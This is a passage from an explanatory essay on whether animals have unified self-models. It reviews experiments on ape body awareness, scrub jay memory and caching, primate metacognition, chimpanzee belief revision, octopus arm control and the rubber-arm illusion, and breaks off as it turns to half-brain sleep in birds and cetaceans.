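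Most of the apes did well with the box without using a mirror to examine themselves. One explanation is that the box requires only a *body schema*, the information that guides movement without requiring conscious thought, while the mirror requires a *body image*, or reflective knowledge of one's own body. If so, the information an ape uses to get off a lid may be unavailable when it looks at its reflection, which would count against a unified self-model. But an ape could also use one body representation for both tasks and fail to examine itself because it has not worked out how mirrors work, or because it has no abscess to look at.

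Vanhooland and colleagues recommend a harder box task, which would spread the scores out, and say that a mark test would have helped. Adding a heavy object, as in Moore's experiment with toddlers, would also be useful. Sometimes an ape acted as the heavy object by sitting on the lid while another ape tried to open it. The success rate counts these failures together with attempts by apes standing on the lid themselves. Separating the two would show whether apes that use mirrors are better at noticing their own bodies in particular, or just better at noticing what is holding a lid down.

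## Tests of whether animals track their own past, knowledge and uncertainty

The crow in the earlier example, which has lost two flight feathers, might remember reaching the far branch last week, when its wing was better. It should trust that memory less before it tries the branch again. To do this, it has to connect what it did in the past with its current state and what it can expect to manage next, and it needs some measure of how sure it is. A unified self-model would make those connections.

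Experimenters cannot see an animal's memories or doubts, so they have to set up choices in which the animal does better by using them. Mirror and box tests cannot detect either, because a mirror shows an animal its body only as it is now, and an ape sitting on the lid of a box can feel the problem as it happens.

### Jays that remember what they hid

California scrub jays, which belong to the crow family, hide food and return for it hours or days later. In 1998 the psychologists Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson used this habit to test what the birds remember. Scrub jays prefer wax worms to peanuts, but worms rot. One group learned in training that worms were fresh after 4 hours and rotten after 124. Each jay then hid worms in one side of a sand-filled tray and peanuts in the other, 120 hours apart, and got the tray back 4 hours after the second hiding. Clayton and Dickinson had removed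 the food and replaced the sand, so the jays could not see or smell any food.

When the worms were 4 hours old, 80 percent of these jays searched the worm side first, but all the jays searched the peanut side first when the worms were 124 hours old. A second group, which had only ever found fresh worms, searched the worm side first after either delay.

The second group helps answer an objection from Suddendorf and his colleague Michael Corballis, who suggested that a jay's memory of where it put the worms might simply fade. If forgetting explained the switch to peanuts, the second group should have switched too.

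Clayton and Dickinson called this ability *episodic-like memory*, because behaviour cannot show whether a jay relives the moment of hiding. According to *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, such a memory must contain what happened, where and when, join these in a single representation, and not fix in advance how the animal will use it. The jays' memory plausibly meets the last condition, since a bird hiding a worm does not know how long it will be away.

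A recent repeat of the experiment gave weaker results. *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays* (Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke, 2025) added two trays in which the birds had hidden nothing. A jay that has forgotten where its worms are should spread its searches over all the other trays, while one that remembers that they have rotted should go to the nuts. Only four of 11 birds completed both tests. After 4 hours, all four looked first in the worm tray, which would happen by chance once in 256 times. After 76 hours, one started with the pine nuts, one with the worms and two with the added trays, much as forgetful birds would. Over the full 20 minutes, the birds searched the pine-nut tray most, but with only four birds that difference could easily be due to chance.

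Even the original result requires little self-knowledge. The jay uses a record of something it did, but that record could consist entirely of facts about the food, such as that the worms are on the left side and are five days old. The bird could pass the test without representing itself as the one who hid them.

Chimpanzees, the most reliable performers on mirror tests, did badly on a test of this kind. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Fail a What-Where-When Task* reports that they relied on associations between places and rewards. Chimpanzees do not depend on stored food to survive, so they may have failed because the task did not suit them, rather than because of limits in their memory. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that an animal with one self-related ability has the others.

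### Jays that had been thieves

Scrub jays also steal from one another's stores. In 2001 Nathan Emery and Clayton compared three groups of seven jays. One group had watched another jay hide food and then stolen it, one had stolen without watching, and one had only watched. Each bird then hid wax worms, either in view of another jay or in private. Three hours later, with nobody watching, it got its tray back along with a new one. The table shows the average number of worms the birds hid again.

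| The jay's past | After hiding food in view | After hiding food in private |
|---|---|---|
| Watched and stole | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| Only stole | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Only watched | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The jays that had stolen food before moved much more of their own hidden food if another jay had seen them hide it, mostly to places the other jay did not know about. The jays that had never stolen moved very little.

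To test whether being watched had just made the thieves restless, Emery and Clayton let them fill one tray in view of another jay and a second in private, one straight after the other, and later returned both. The birds re-hid an average of 2 worms from the tray they had filled in view and 0.14 from the other, so they evidently remembered which tray they had filled while being watched.

This is closer to a self-model than the memory for worms and peanuts, because a jay's own past thefts changed how it protected its food. A thief may expect other jays to steal as it once did, or it may have learned from stealing that hidden food disappears, without thinking about what another bird might do. The groups were also small, and Emery and Clayton tested each one separately rather than comparing thieves with non-thieves directly. *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) show episodic-like memory* acknowledges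 that later work on the Eurasian jay, a related species, did not replicate the evidence for several similar tactics.

The same study cites evidence that Eurasian jays can overcome what they want now to prepare for what they will want later. Birch and colleagues add that ravens plan ahead when offered tools or tokens for a later task unlike anything they would meet in the wild. They consider the evidence for such mental time travel particularly strong in corvids, but note that critics dispute it. The jay result matters more here because the bird has to act on a desire it expects to have later, which conflicts with what it wants now.

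### Declining a test

Researchers study metacognition, the monitoring of one's own knowledge or uncertainty, mostly with the *opt-out design*, which *When does metacognition evolve in the opt-out paradigm?* distinguishes from tests of whether animals seek more information or bet on their answers. A typical version has four steps:

1. The animal studies something, such as a picture.
2. After a delay, it can take a memory test or decline it.
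3. A correct answer earns a good reward and a mistake earns nothing. Declining earns a smaller reward that is certain.
4. On some trials the animal has to take the test, which shows how well it does when it cannot decline.

In an early test in the 1990s, the psychologist David Smith and his colleagues taught a bottlenose dolphin to press one paddle for a particular high tone and another for anything lower. A third paddle let the dolphin skip the trial, which it did mainly for tones so close to the high one that it often got them wrong.

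The animal may have felt unsure, or it may just have learned that skipping those tones earned more. If a correct answer earns four fish and skipping earns three, an animal that gets a tone right 60 percent of the time averages 2.4 fish by answering, so skipping is better. Ordinary learning from rewards could teach it to skip that tone even if it didn't monitor its own knowledge. Honeybees also opt out of hard trials, which is a reason to take this explanation seriously.

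*Metacognition in nonhuman primates* describes several ways to deal with the objection. Some experimenters checked whether animals transferred the opt-out response to new tasks. Others withheld rewards and penalties until the end of a batch of trials, so that an animal could not easily connect a particular stimulus with its outcome.

The best control is to make the animal decide whether to take a test before it sees the test. Robert Hampton did this with two rhesus macaques in 2001. Each monkey saw a picture, waited, and then chose whether to take a test that required finding that picture among four. There was no difficult stimulus on the screen to avoid when the monkey chose, but trials differed in whether it still remembered the picture.

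Comparing accuracy on chosen and compulsory tests then shows whether the monkey used that variation. Suppose it remembers the picture on 60 percent of trials and has to guess among the four on the rest. If it must always take the test, it scores 60 + (40 × ¼) = 70 percent. If it declines at random, it still scores 70 percent on the tests it takes. If it declines whenever it has forgotten, it scores 100 percent on them. Hampton's monkeys were more accurate on chosen tests than on compulsory ones, and they declined far more often when he had shown them no picture.

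A later experiment with macaques extended this to memory for the order of events. The monkeys saw a series of images and then had to judge the order of two of them, which is harder when few images separate the two. *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* reports that they declined the harder pairs more often and again did better on tests they chose to take. They must have seen the pair before declining, so this version lacks Hampton's main safeguard. But the difficulty came from the monkey's memory of the series, not from the images themselves.

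Much of the evidence for great apes comes from a simpler test. Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter hid food in one of several tubes, and apes that had not seen the hiding were more likely to bend down and look inside before choosing. An ape could do this by following a rule such as "search until you see food", so the macaque results are better evidence.

Hampton's monkeys may have learned to decline tests when a memory was faint, much as they might learn to avoid a faint light, without having any thoughts about their own memory. They would still have a limited kind of self-model, because the faintness is a fact about themselves that they use to decide what to do.

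### Apes that had looked through the barrier

An animal that knows what it could and couldn't see in the past might use this to work out what someone else can see. Kano, Krupenye and colleagues tested this in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (2019) with 29 chimpanzees, 14 bonobos and four orangutans. Each ape spent a few minutes with a white cloth barrier, which was see-through at close range for 24 of them and opaque for the other 23. The two barriers looked identical from a distance.

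All the apes then watched the same video. A man saw someone in an ape costume hide an object in one of two boxes, and then went behind the barrier. While he was there, the costumed person moved the object to the other box and then took it away. The man came back and reached out midway between the boxes for six seconds. An ape that knew the barrier was opaque should have expected him to try the first box, where he had last seen the object.

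An eye tracker recorded where the apes looked during those six seconds. Each ape's score was (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*), where *a* is the time it spent looking at the first box and *b* the time it spent looking at the other, so scores could run from −1 to 1. Apes with experience of the opaque barrier looked longer at the first box, while those with experience of the see-through barrier had no clear preference. The difference was significant (*p* = 0.033).

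This is modest evidence. Seventeen of the 47 apes looked at neither box during the reach, so the result rests on 30 animals, and which box the apes looked at first did not differ between the groups. Researchers have also had trouble replicating results from this version of the design in people. As further support, Kano and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which chimpanzees competing for food preferred to steal from behind an opaque screen rather than from behind an identical-looking one they had previously seen through.

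All the apes saw the same video, so a rule such as "people search where they last saw things" cannot explain why the groups differed. Kano and colleagues concede that the apes might have learned a physical fact, that this cloth blocks the view, and applied it to the man without considering what he believed. Either way, the apes used their own past experience to predict something new, but the prediction was about another individual.

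### Chimpanzees that change their minds

More recently, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues tested whether apes keep track of why they believe something. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (2025), they hid food from chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda. Each chimpanzee got a clue pointing to one box and made a choice, then got a clue pointing to another box and could choose again. In the first experiment, the strong clue was a view into the box through glass, and the weak clue was a rattle when the box was shaken. In the second, the strong clue was a rattle and the weak clue was traces of food behind the box, according to Projeto GAP's *Chimpanzees change their minds based on evidence, demonstrating, like us, rational thinking* (2025).

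The chimpanzees switched much more often when the second clue was the stronger one. They followed sight over a rattle but a rattle over crumbs, so they were not just following a favourite type of clue. But an animal that simply ranked sight above sound and sound above crumbs would have made the same choices.

404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds* describes another experiment that makes the ranking explanation less likely. The researchers either repeated a weak clue, by shaking the box again, or added a new one, such as by dropping in a second piece of food. The chimpanzees were more likely to change their minds when the clue gave them new information.

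The most impressive experiment, reported in *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), tested whether 22 chimpanzees would change their choice after the clue behind it was undermined. After a chimpanzee had picked a box because it rattled, the experimenter took out either a stone, which would explain the noise without any food, or a leaf, which would not explain it. In a visual version, the food that the animal had apparently seen through blurry glass turned out to be a picture of an apple. The chimpanzees switched more often when the discovery undermined their evidence. Disappointment alone cannot explain the difference, because a leaf is as disappointing to a hungry chimpanzee as a stone.

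Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees evaluate evidence metacognitively, but their results don't require that conclusion. A chimpanzee could reason only about the box, concluding that a stone made the noise and there may be no food inside, without representing its own belief or its reasons for it. Christopher Krupenye, who did not take part in the study, told Scientific American that he is agnostic about what the animals' reflection contains (*Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*).

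Another experiment comes closer to testing self-knowledge. A chimpanzee chose one of two boxes, with or without evidence, and then saw a competitor choose the other, also with or without evidence. Chimpanzees changed their minds more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only they themselves had it (*p* = 0.043). They may have compared what they knew with what the competitor knew. But both animals' evidence differed between the two situations, so a chimpanzee that just copied well-informed competitors would behave the same way.

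Other tests suggest that this kind of reasoning is neither universal nor easy to detect. Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues (2025), in *Nonverbal Rationality?*, found that two-year-old children, dogs and pigs responded unselectively when one of two informants proved unreliable. Great apes also gave mixed results in a task with two pairs of cups and one piece of food in each pair. The ape chooses a cup, and the experimenter reveals what is in it. If the cup is empty, the food must be in the other cup of that pair, so the ape should choose that one next. If the cup contains food, the ape should switch to the other pair. An ape choosing at random among the three remaining cups would switch 67 percent of the time. In an earlier study, chimpanzees switched on 52 percent of trials with an empty cup and 85 percent with a full one. *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism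 task* reports a smaller difference for great apes as a group, 60 percent with an empty cup and 69 percent with a full one, and no sign of the expected pattern in the chimpanzees tested.

### Memory, confidence and the body in one animal

None of these experiments measured memory, confidence and knowledge of the body in the same individuals. The jays that remembered their worms were not tested on judging gaps, and Hampton's macaques were not tested on getting off a mat. The results therefore cannot show whether these abilities share information. Birch and colleagues, who treat integration across time and selfhood as separate dimensions, hope for a standard set of tests but say the field does not have one yet.

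Jays would be good candidates. Worsfold and colleagues noticed that their birds sometimes poked at a precise spot and sometimes swept an open beak across the surface, and suggest that pokes may indicate confidence. Pokes also followed the age of the worms more closely than sweeps did. If this pattern holds in more birds, researchers could measure a jay's memory and its confidence in a single search, then test the same bird with openings of different sizes.

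Adding a small weight to a bird would be an even more direct test if the bird could decline the jump. A crow could first learn to choose between a long jump to a large reward and a short hop to a small one, and then get used to the weight while walking. If it declined the long jump the first time it faced that choice with the weight on, it would have combined a memory of what it could do before with information about its present body and some estimate of its chances.

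## Octopuses: independent arms, central control and the question of one self or several

A crow's memories and its sense of its own wings both depend on one brain, which could combine them. But an octopus has most of its neurons in its arms. Its ancestors also separated from ours long before either lineage had a large brain, so octopuses are a good test of whether a unified self-model can evolve in a nervous system with a very different layout.

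### Eight arms and a narrow connection

An octopus has about 500 million neurons, more than any other invertebrate. The philosopher Carls-Diamante (2022), in *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?*, gives these estimates for the three main parts of its nervous system:

| Part | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Central brain | 45–50 million |
| Two optic lobes, which process vision | 120–180 million |
| Eight arms | 350 million |

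Each arm has about 44 million neurons, nearly as many as the central brain. A nerve cord runs down the middle of the arm, with a ganglion (a cluster of neurons) at the base of each of its 200 to 300 suckers. A sucker 3 millimetres across has tens of thousands of receptors for taste and touch, while a similar area of a human fingertip has a few hundred touch receptors.

Most of what an octopus's suckers sense cannot reach the brain in full detail. Sivitilli, Smith and Gire (2022), in *Lessons for Robotics From the Control Architecture of the Octopus*, report that the suckers have 18 million sensory neurons but only 140,000 fibres enter the brain from the arms, about one for every 130 neurons. In the other direction, 32,000 fibres carry commands to about 3 million motor neurons, so the brain cannot control the muscles one by one. It seems to send a general command, such as "reach", and circuits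 in the arm work out the details. A ring of nerve fibres also joins the arms' nerve cords at the base, connecting the arms to each other without going through the brain.

A narrow connection between the arms and the brain does not make the arms separate agents. The human eye has a similar ratio, with around 100 million light receptors and roughly a million fibres to the brain, and nobody concludes that the eye has a self. Which information gets through and what the animal can do with it matter more than how narrow the connection is.

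### A brain without a map of the body

In mammals, neighbouring patches of the motor cortex control neighbouring parts of the body. Stimulating one patch makes a finger twitch, and stimulating another moves the lips. In *Nonsomatotopic Organization of the Higher Motor Centers in Octopus* (2009), Zullo, Sumbre and colleagues looked for a similar map in the basal lobes, the highest movement centres in the octopus brain, by stimulating them with electrodes while the animals moved freely.

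MindBlog's *How would you control eight legs* (2009) describes electrical stimulation of the octopus brain through 35 electrodes. Low voltages produced simple responses, such as a change in skin colour or a small eyelid movement, and higher voltages produced inking or jet-propelled swimming. No site moved one arm on its own. The sites that produced the components of each movement were spread over wide regions rather than grouped by body part.

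Carls-Diamante infers that the brain represents kinds of action instead of parts of the body, and that it may be unable to tell the arms apart by feel. The first inference is reasonable, but the second goes further than the evidence, because the experiment tested which movements could be started by applying a current to one group of lobes, not what information the brain receives from the arms. A self-model also does not need to be laid out like a map, as long as the animal can use the information.

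An octopus may also choose an arm without much of a map of its own body. Byrne, Kuba and colleagues (2006), in *Octopus arm choice is strongly influenced by eye use*, found that octopuses usually touched an object first with the arm directly between the object and the eye they were looking with. An animal following that rule would reach with a suitable arm even if it knew very little about where the other seven were.

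### What an arm can do without a brain

The suckers of a severed octopus arm keep gripping things for up to three hours. In early experiments that Carls-Diamante describes, they gripped more strongly than suckers on an intact animal. When researchers pricked a severed arm with a needle, its skin flinched, and the whole arm pulled away and bent to turn its suckers towards the needle. A severed arm will accept a sardine but reject one soaked in bitter quinine, according to *Designing Brains for Pain*. Isolated arms also reach in almost exactly the same way as arms on a living octopus.

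Groups of arms can also coordinate without the brain. If researchers touch one arm, the nearest arm turns towards the spot, even after they have disconnected both arms' nerves from the brain. Sivitilli and colleagues think the nerve ring carries information about how the arms are arranged. Cutting an arm's connection to the ring disrupts its coordination with the others when the octopus crawls.

This shows that the arms contain much of the machinery for movement, but it is weaker evidence that they act independently in a living octopus. People with a severed spinal cord can still pull a leg away from something painful that they cannot feel, and the strong grip of a severed arm suggests that the brain normally restrains the suckers. *Designing Brains for Pain* describes experiments in which octopuses stopped rejecting objects after losing the upper part of the brain, but could still reject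 them if surgeons spared one region of it. The brain can therefore switch off this reflex in a living octopus, even though an arm can perform it without a brain.

### Suckers that don't grip octopus skin

An octopus doesn't constantly get stuck to itself, even though its suckers grip almost anything they touch. Nesher, Levy and colleagues (2014) found out why in *Self-recognition mechanism between skin and suckers*. Severed arms readily gripped other objects but never attached themselves to octopus skin.

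Scientific American's *Why Don't Octopuses Get Stuck To Themselves?* describes several of the tests. When the researchers covered half of a plastic dish with octopus skin, suckers on the bare half gripped it, while neighbouring suckers on the skin did not. Severed arms did grip a skinned arm. Suckers held only very gently to dishes coated with an extract of octopus skin. National Geographic's *Why Octopus Arms Don't Get Tangled* reports that an extract of fish skin did not have this effect. Octopus skin must therefore contain a chemical that blocks the grip.

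This mechanism distinguishes the octopus's body from the rest of the world without a central self-model, since it still works in an arm disconnected from the brain. Neighbouring suckers respond differently at the same moment. The chemical label on the skin lets the octopus avoid grabbing itself without knowing where its arms are or predicting their positions, so for this it needs no equivalent of the efference copy used to predict what the eyes will see.

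The suckers also do not attach to the skin of other octopuses, so they do not distinguish self from other. This does little harm, since octopuses are mostly solitary and nearly all the octopus skin they touch is their own.

Living octopuses sometimes grabbed severed arms by the skin, so the brain can apparently override the reflex. They also treated other octopuses' arms as food more often than their own. This preference is better evidence of a self-model than the reflex is, because the animal seems to use information about its own taste or smell to decide what to eat. The psychologist Jennifer Mather told National Geographic that octopuses might base a sense of self on chemical cues, since their appearance changes too much for vision to be useful.

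But an octopus has touched its own skin all its life, so it may avoid its own arm only because the taste is familiar. Familiarity could also explain why wrasses left photographs of their own faces alone. Researchers could test this in octopuses by offering one an arm from another that had shared its water for weeks.

### One arm in a maze

For decades, octopuses failed tasks that required them to combine what they saw with the position of an arm. The zoologist Martin Wells argued that there was no evidence that any soft-bodied animal's nervous system could do this. *Octopus vulgaris uses visual information to determine the location of its arm* (Gutnick, Byrne and colleagues, 2011) showed that octopuses can do it if the task suits them.

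The researchers built a transparent maze that let in only one arm. The octopus had to push the arm up a tube, out of the water and into one of three compartments. A visual mark showed which compartment held food, and the octopus could not find it by taste because the arm was in the air. NeuroDojo's *Hand hand hand hand hand hand hand hand* (2011) reports that six of the seven animals learned the task, each after at least 60 trials. When the researchers blacked out the maze, the trained octopuses did no better than chance.

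An octopus can therefore use its eyes to guide a single arm, even though Zullo and colleagues found no site in the basal lobes that moved just one arm. But the octopus could watch the arm through the maze's clear walls and steer it by sight, so this experiment does not show that the brain receives information about the arm's position from the arm itself.

*Use of Peripheral Sensory Information for Central Nervous Control of Arm Movement* (Gutnick, Zullo and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which octopuses had to find food without using vision. Six octopuses had an opaque, Y-shaped maze in which food was always available on the same side, left for some animals and right for others. The other side also held food, but a net blocked it. Another six had a maze with one rough and one smooth branch. The branches could swap sides, so each animal had to learn which texture led to food.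 Five of the six octopuses in each group succeeded, according to *Do octopuses’ arms have a mind of their own?*, a report from OIST, the Japanese institute where Gutnick worked.

Octopuses given direction as the clue pushed or unrolled the arm quickly into one branch. In the group given texture as the clue, the arm searched slowly, felt the surface, and then either continued or switched to the other branch.

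After an octopus learned either task, it could also succeed with arms it had not used in the maze before. Gutnick and colleagues conclude that the brain learns the task and makes that learning available to every arm. Gutnick prefers to describe the animal as having "one brain and eight very clever arms", rather than nine brains.

This resembles the transfer between eyes in pigeons, and it is good evidence that the arms don't each learn for themselves. Learning in the brain is the more likely explanation, but the nerve ring might also carry what one arm has learned to another. The researchers could test this by cutting an arm's connection to the ring, leaving its connection to the brain, and checking whether training still transfers.

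The mazes also provide different evidence about self-knowledge. "Rough means food" is a fact about the maze, so its transfer shows that the octopus shares information between arms, but not that this includes information about itself. "Push to the right" is closer to a self-model because it concerns the animal's own movement. Gutnick thinks the brain gets some sense of movement from the arm. The brain could instead remember the command it sent, since these octopuses moved fast and the brain seems to set the direction of a reach in advance. In either case, information about a past action guides the next one, even when a different arm performs it.

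Some information apparently stays in the arms. Wells found that octopuses could not learn to tell objects apart by weight, and Sivitilli and colleagues take this as a sign that weight information does not reach the higher centres. They add that nobody has found detailed information about the relative positions of the suckers there either, although the arm ganglia have it. Kaneko's chimpanzees showed a milder version of this division, since they used a cursor's path to steer but hardly used it to judge which cursor was theirs. However, Wells was wrong about vision and arm position, so a better task might show that octopuses can learn to distinguish weights too.

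### Calling in more arms

An octopus hunting in a crevice usually cannot see its prey and uses several arms at once. In *How octopuses use and recruit additional arms*, Gendreau, Boucaud and colleagues (2025) recreated these conditions with an artificial rock dome. Its four bent entrances let the octopus reach inside but not see in. Fourteen octopuses searched the dome over 117 trials. In each trial, the dome contained a live crab, a frozen crab, a plastic crab, a plastic rock or a disc of crab-flavoured jelly. The researchers filmed the arms through a glass wall.

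The first arm to enter was one of the front four in 75 percent of trials, but over the whole search the octopuses explored with all eight arms about equally. They most often had three to five arms inside at once, while the others held on to the outside. After one arm touched the object, another often joined it, which the researchers recorded 394 times. The joining arm was an immediate neighbour of the first 44 percent of the time. If each of the seven other arms had been equally likely to join, the figure would have been 29 percent, because two of the seven are neighbours.

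Local control can explain the preference for neighbours, since a touched arm attracts its neighbour even without the brain. It is harder to explain the remaining 56 percent of recruitments this way, because they involved more distant arms, usually ones that happened to be near an entrance. Gendreau and colleagues think the brain and the arms probably regulate this coordination together.

That is plausible, but they only filmed behaviour. The ring could relay a signal to a distant arm, or an arm already exploring near the entrance might have found the object by itself. The study shows that octopuses coordinate their arms flexibly without seeing them, but not how much of this the brain does.

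### The rubber arm

Mirror tests have revealed little about what octopuses know of their own bodies. Schnell, Farndale Wright and Clayton (2023), in *The Inner Lives of Cephalopods*, report that common octopuses touched marks on their skin, but also did so without a mirror and touched sham marks, presumably because they could feel or taste something there. In Kieseler, Maechler and colleagues' *Octopus bimaculoides can learn to utilize a mirror* (2026), three octopuses learned to find a reward using its reflection. Marmosets can do this without recognising themselves, so the result is better evidence of how octopuses understand space than of how they understand themselves.

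Researchers also use the rubber-hand illusion to study body ownership, which means treating a limb or body as one's own. An experimenter hides a person's hand and strokes it in time with a visible rubber hand. Most people soon report that the rubber hand feels like part of their body, and they react when someone threatens it. Mice show a similar effect with a rubber tail, and macaques with an artificial hand.

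Sumire Kawashima and Yuzuru Ikeda tested the rubber arm illusion on six plain-body octopuses and concluded that the animals experience ownership of their arms (*Rubber arm illusion in octopus*, 2025). The researchers hid one of the octopus's arms behind a partition and placed a realistic arm made of soft gel where the animal could see it. They stroked both arms at corresponding places for about eight seconds (Scientific American, *Freaky ‘Rubber Hand’ Illusion Works on Octopuses, Too*), then pinched only the fake one with tweezers.

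The table shows how often the octopuses pulled back the real arm, using figures from Cadete and Longo (2025), in *Body ownership*.

| Before the pinch | What the condition tests | Trials with arm withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Stroking in time, arms in the same posture | The illusion | 79% |
| Stroking out of time | Whether any stroking is enough | 10% or less |
| No stroking | Whether seeing a pinch is enough | 10% or less |
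| Real arm curved, fake arm straight | Whether the illusion needs matching postures | 10% or less |

After synchronised stroking, the octopuses also changed posture in 56 percent of trials, changed colour in 47 percent and fled in 25 percent. They almost never did these things in the control conditions. The percentages are of trials, not animals, and the researchers tested only the six octopuses that met their conditions, so the effect may be less common in octopuses generally. Still, the difference between 79 percent and 10 percent is very large.

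### What a defensive reaction can show

The tweezers never touched the octopus, and a severed arm could not have seen them. To respond as they did, the octopuses had to combine what they saw happening to the fake arm with what they had just felt on a real one. This combined information then affected the hidden arm, the skin and sometimes the movement of the whole body, which is strong evidence against the idea that sensory information from each arm stays within that arm.

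If the octopuses stopped responding in the posture condition because the real arm was curved and the fake one straight, some part of the nervous system must have compared the felt shape of the real arm with the seen shape of the fake one. The brain would then receive more detailed information about posture than Carls-Diamante suggested.

The main alternative is that the octopuses learned to expect a touch when they saw one, without treating the fake arm as their own. For several seconds, each stroke they saw came with a stroke they felt, so they may have expected to feel the pinch too. The posture condition counts against this, because mismatched arms should have produced the same expectation if only timing mattered. But strokes along a curved arm may have felt as if they ran in a different direction from the ones the octopus saw. Stroking a straight block of gel that looks nothing like an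 arm would be a useful control. If the octopuses withdrew when someone pinched the block, learned expectation would be the better explanation.

Cadete and Longo acknowledge that defensive reactions could occur without any experience of ownership, but they think the combination of several senses and several kinds of reaction makes conscious awareness more likely. The combination of senses is informative, but the variety of reactions is weaker evidence than it seems, because one alarm signal could make an octopus pull back, change colour and flee. The philosopher Kristin Andrews told Scientific American that the result suggests octopuses are "self-conscious", in the sense that they have some awareness of the body. The result could support awareness of the body at most, because the experiment did not test whether an octopus thinks about itself.

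All the reactions were defensive, which limits what they show about a unified self-model. If the illusion changes the octopus's general information about its body, it should also affect where the animal reaches. Researchers could test this by placing the fake arm a few centimetres to one side of the hidden real arm, stroking both, and then letting the octopus reach for food with the real one. If it misses in the direction expected from the fake arm's position, defence and reaching probably use the same information.

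### One self, nine or a changing number

People who ask how many selves an octopus has are usually asking how many subjects of experience it has. An octopus could have several self-models but only one subject, because an arm might use information about its own posture to guide its movements without experiencing anything.

Carls-Diamante has made the most detailed case for several selves. In 2019 she argued that each arm is a cognitive system in its own right, because it stores its own movement programmes, has only sparse connections to the brain and keeps working after amputation. In 2022 she raised the possibility that each arm also has its own field of consciousness. She cites a proposal that the arm's nervous system forms a map of its suckers and remembers for minutes, perhaps up to an hour, what they touched.

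The severed arms support part of this. An arm that uses information about its own muscles and suckers to bend towards a needle has a small self-model. But in intact animals, what one arm learned in a maze helped the others, and a pinch that only the eyes could detect made one arm withdraw. Neither should have happened if each arm were an independent system. Carls-Diamante herself says that evidence for unity is accumulating, but leaves the question open.

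*Octopuses (Probably) Don't Have Nine Minds*, written by the philosopher Joe Gottlieb for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, puts the probability that octopuses normally contain up to nine subjects capable of welfare at 2.5 percent. Gottlieb grants that there is some evidence that the arms have minds in a weak sense, but finds no evidence that they are conscious. His estimate depends heavily on his starting assumption that an animal contains one subject unless there is good evidence for more, and nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in an arm. The low figure therefore reflects a lack of evidence for extra subjects more than evidence against them.

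His best evidence for unity is Robyn Crook's study of pain in pygmy octopuses. When Crook injected acetic acid into an octopus's arm, the animal groomed the injection site, and it stopped when she numbed the site. It also avoided the chamber where it had received the injection and preferred one where it had been given the anaesthetic. An injury to one arm therefore changed where the whole animal went. This does not show that the octopus remembered which arm had hurt, because it need only have learned that one chamber was bad.

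Mather also argues for unity in *The Case for Octopus Consciousness* (2021), which discusses the two sides of the brain as well as the arms. An octopus that learns a task with one eye can later do it with the other, though less accurately. Removing the vertical lobes, which are important for visual memory, impairs this transfer. In Kawashima and Ikeda's *Cross-modal object recognition and reliability between visual and tactile senses in octopus* (2025), octopuses also recognised objects across touch and sight. These findings show that octopuses combine information about the world, but provide little evidence about whether they combine information about themselves.

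The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith takes a position in between. In his 2020 book *Metazoa*, he took seriously the idea that an octopus has "multiple selves", one for the brain and one for each arm. According to Gottlieb, Godfrey-Smith favours the view that the number of selves depends on the situation, and that even when an octopus contains more than one subject, they may share feelings such as a single pain. Some philosophers take a similar view of people whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected.

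Crook's results are equally consistent with shared pain and with a single subject. The maze experiments support the idea that control changes with the task. Octopuses that had learned a direction pushed the arm straight to the food, whereas those looking for a texture let it explore first. But the number of selves need not change with the amount of control. A pianist, for example, remains one self while paying more attention to individual fingers in a difficult piece than in a familiar one.

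Smithsonian Magazine's *Octopuses fall for the rubber hand illusion just like humans* reports that Godfrey-Smith told New Scientist the rubber-arm result suggests "quite a rich body image". Together, that result and the maze experiments make a partly unified self-model most likely. The brain seems to receive enough information about an arm to choose a direction, learn from a touch and defend the body, while much of the detail about the arm's muscles and suckers stays in the arm. Most of this evidence comes from one arm at a time, so it is still unclear whether an octopus can keep track of all eight.

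## Birds and cetaceans: half-brain sleep and partly independent hemispheres

In birds and cetaceans (whales, dolphins and porpoises), the two hemispheres of the brain may work partly independently. They have relatively few direct connections, and one can sleep while the other stays awake. If an animal's self-model needed both hemispheres to work together, it should fail or shrink whenever one of them fell asleep.

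### Half a brain asleep

Electrodes on a mammal's brain pick up large, slow waves during deep sleep and small, fast ones when the animal is awake. In *unihemispheric sleep*, slow waves appear in one hemisphere while the other shows the waking pattern. The eye opposite the sleeping hemisphere is usually shut and the other open, because most or all of the nerve fibres from each eye cross to the opposite side of the brain.

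John Lilly, an early dolphin researcher, noticed that dolphins rest with one eye open, and suggested in 1964 that they might sleep with half the brain at a time. *Cetacean sleep* (Lyamin, Manger and colleagues, 2008) recounts that Lev Mukhametov and a colleague made the first brain recordings from four bottlenose dolphins in 1973, and that later recordings confirmed his suggestion. Each hemisphere gets about four hours of slow-wave sleep a day. Weaker slow waves sometimes appear on both sides at once, but in the five cetacean species tested, nobody has recorded deep slow waves in both hemispheres at once for more than a few seconds of natural sleep.

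Some biologists doubt that this is sleep, because the animals keep moving. *Is Sleep Essential?* lists evidence that it is. The slow waves also appear on only one side of the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and dolphins respond less, or not at all, while swimming in the slow circles that go with this state.

Cetaceans apparently get deep sleep in only half the brain at a time, but fur seals and birds can switch between half-brain and whole-brain sleep. On land, fur seals sleep mostly with both hemispheres. During two weeks in seawater, they got slow-wave sleep every day by sleeping with one hemisphere at a time, according to *The missing cost of ecological sleep loss*. A seal sleeping this way floats on its side and paddles with one front flipper, which the waking hemisphere presumably controls. Dolphins swim and steer with the whole body during half-brain sleep, so *Local Aspects of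 Avian Non-REM and REM Sleep* concludes that some of the movement systems below the cortex must be awake on both sides. A dolphin therefore has common control of its body even when half its cortex is asleep.

The same review counts three separate origins of half-brain sleep in mammals, one each in the ancestors of dolphins, fur seals and manatees. All three lineages had moved from land into water, and life in the water explains this convergence better than intelligence does.

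### How ducks and frigatebirds use the waking half

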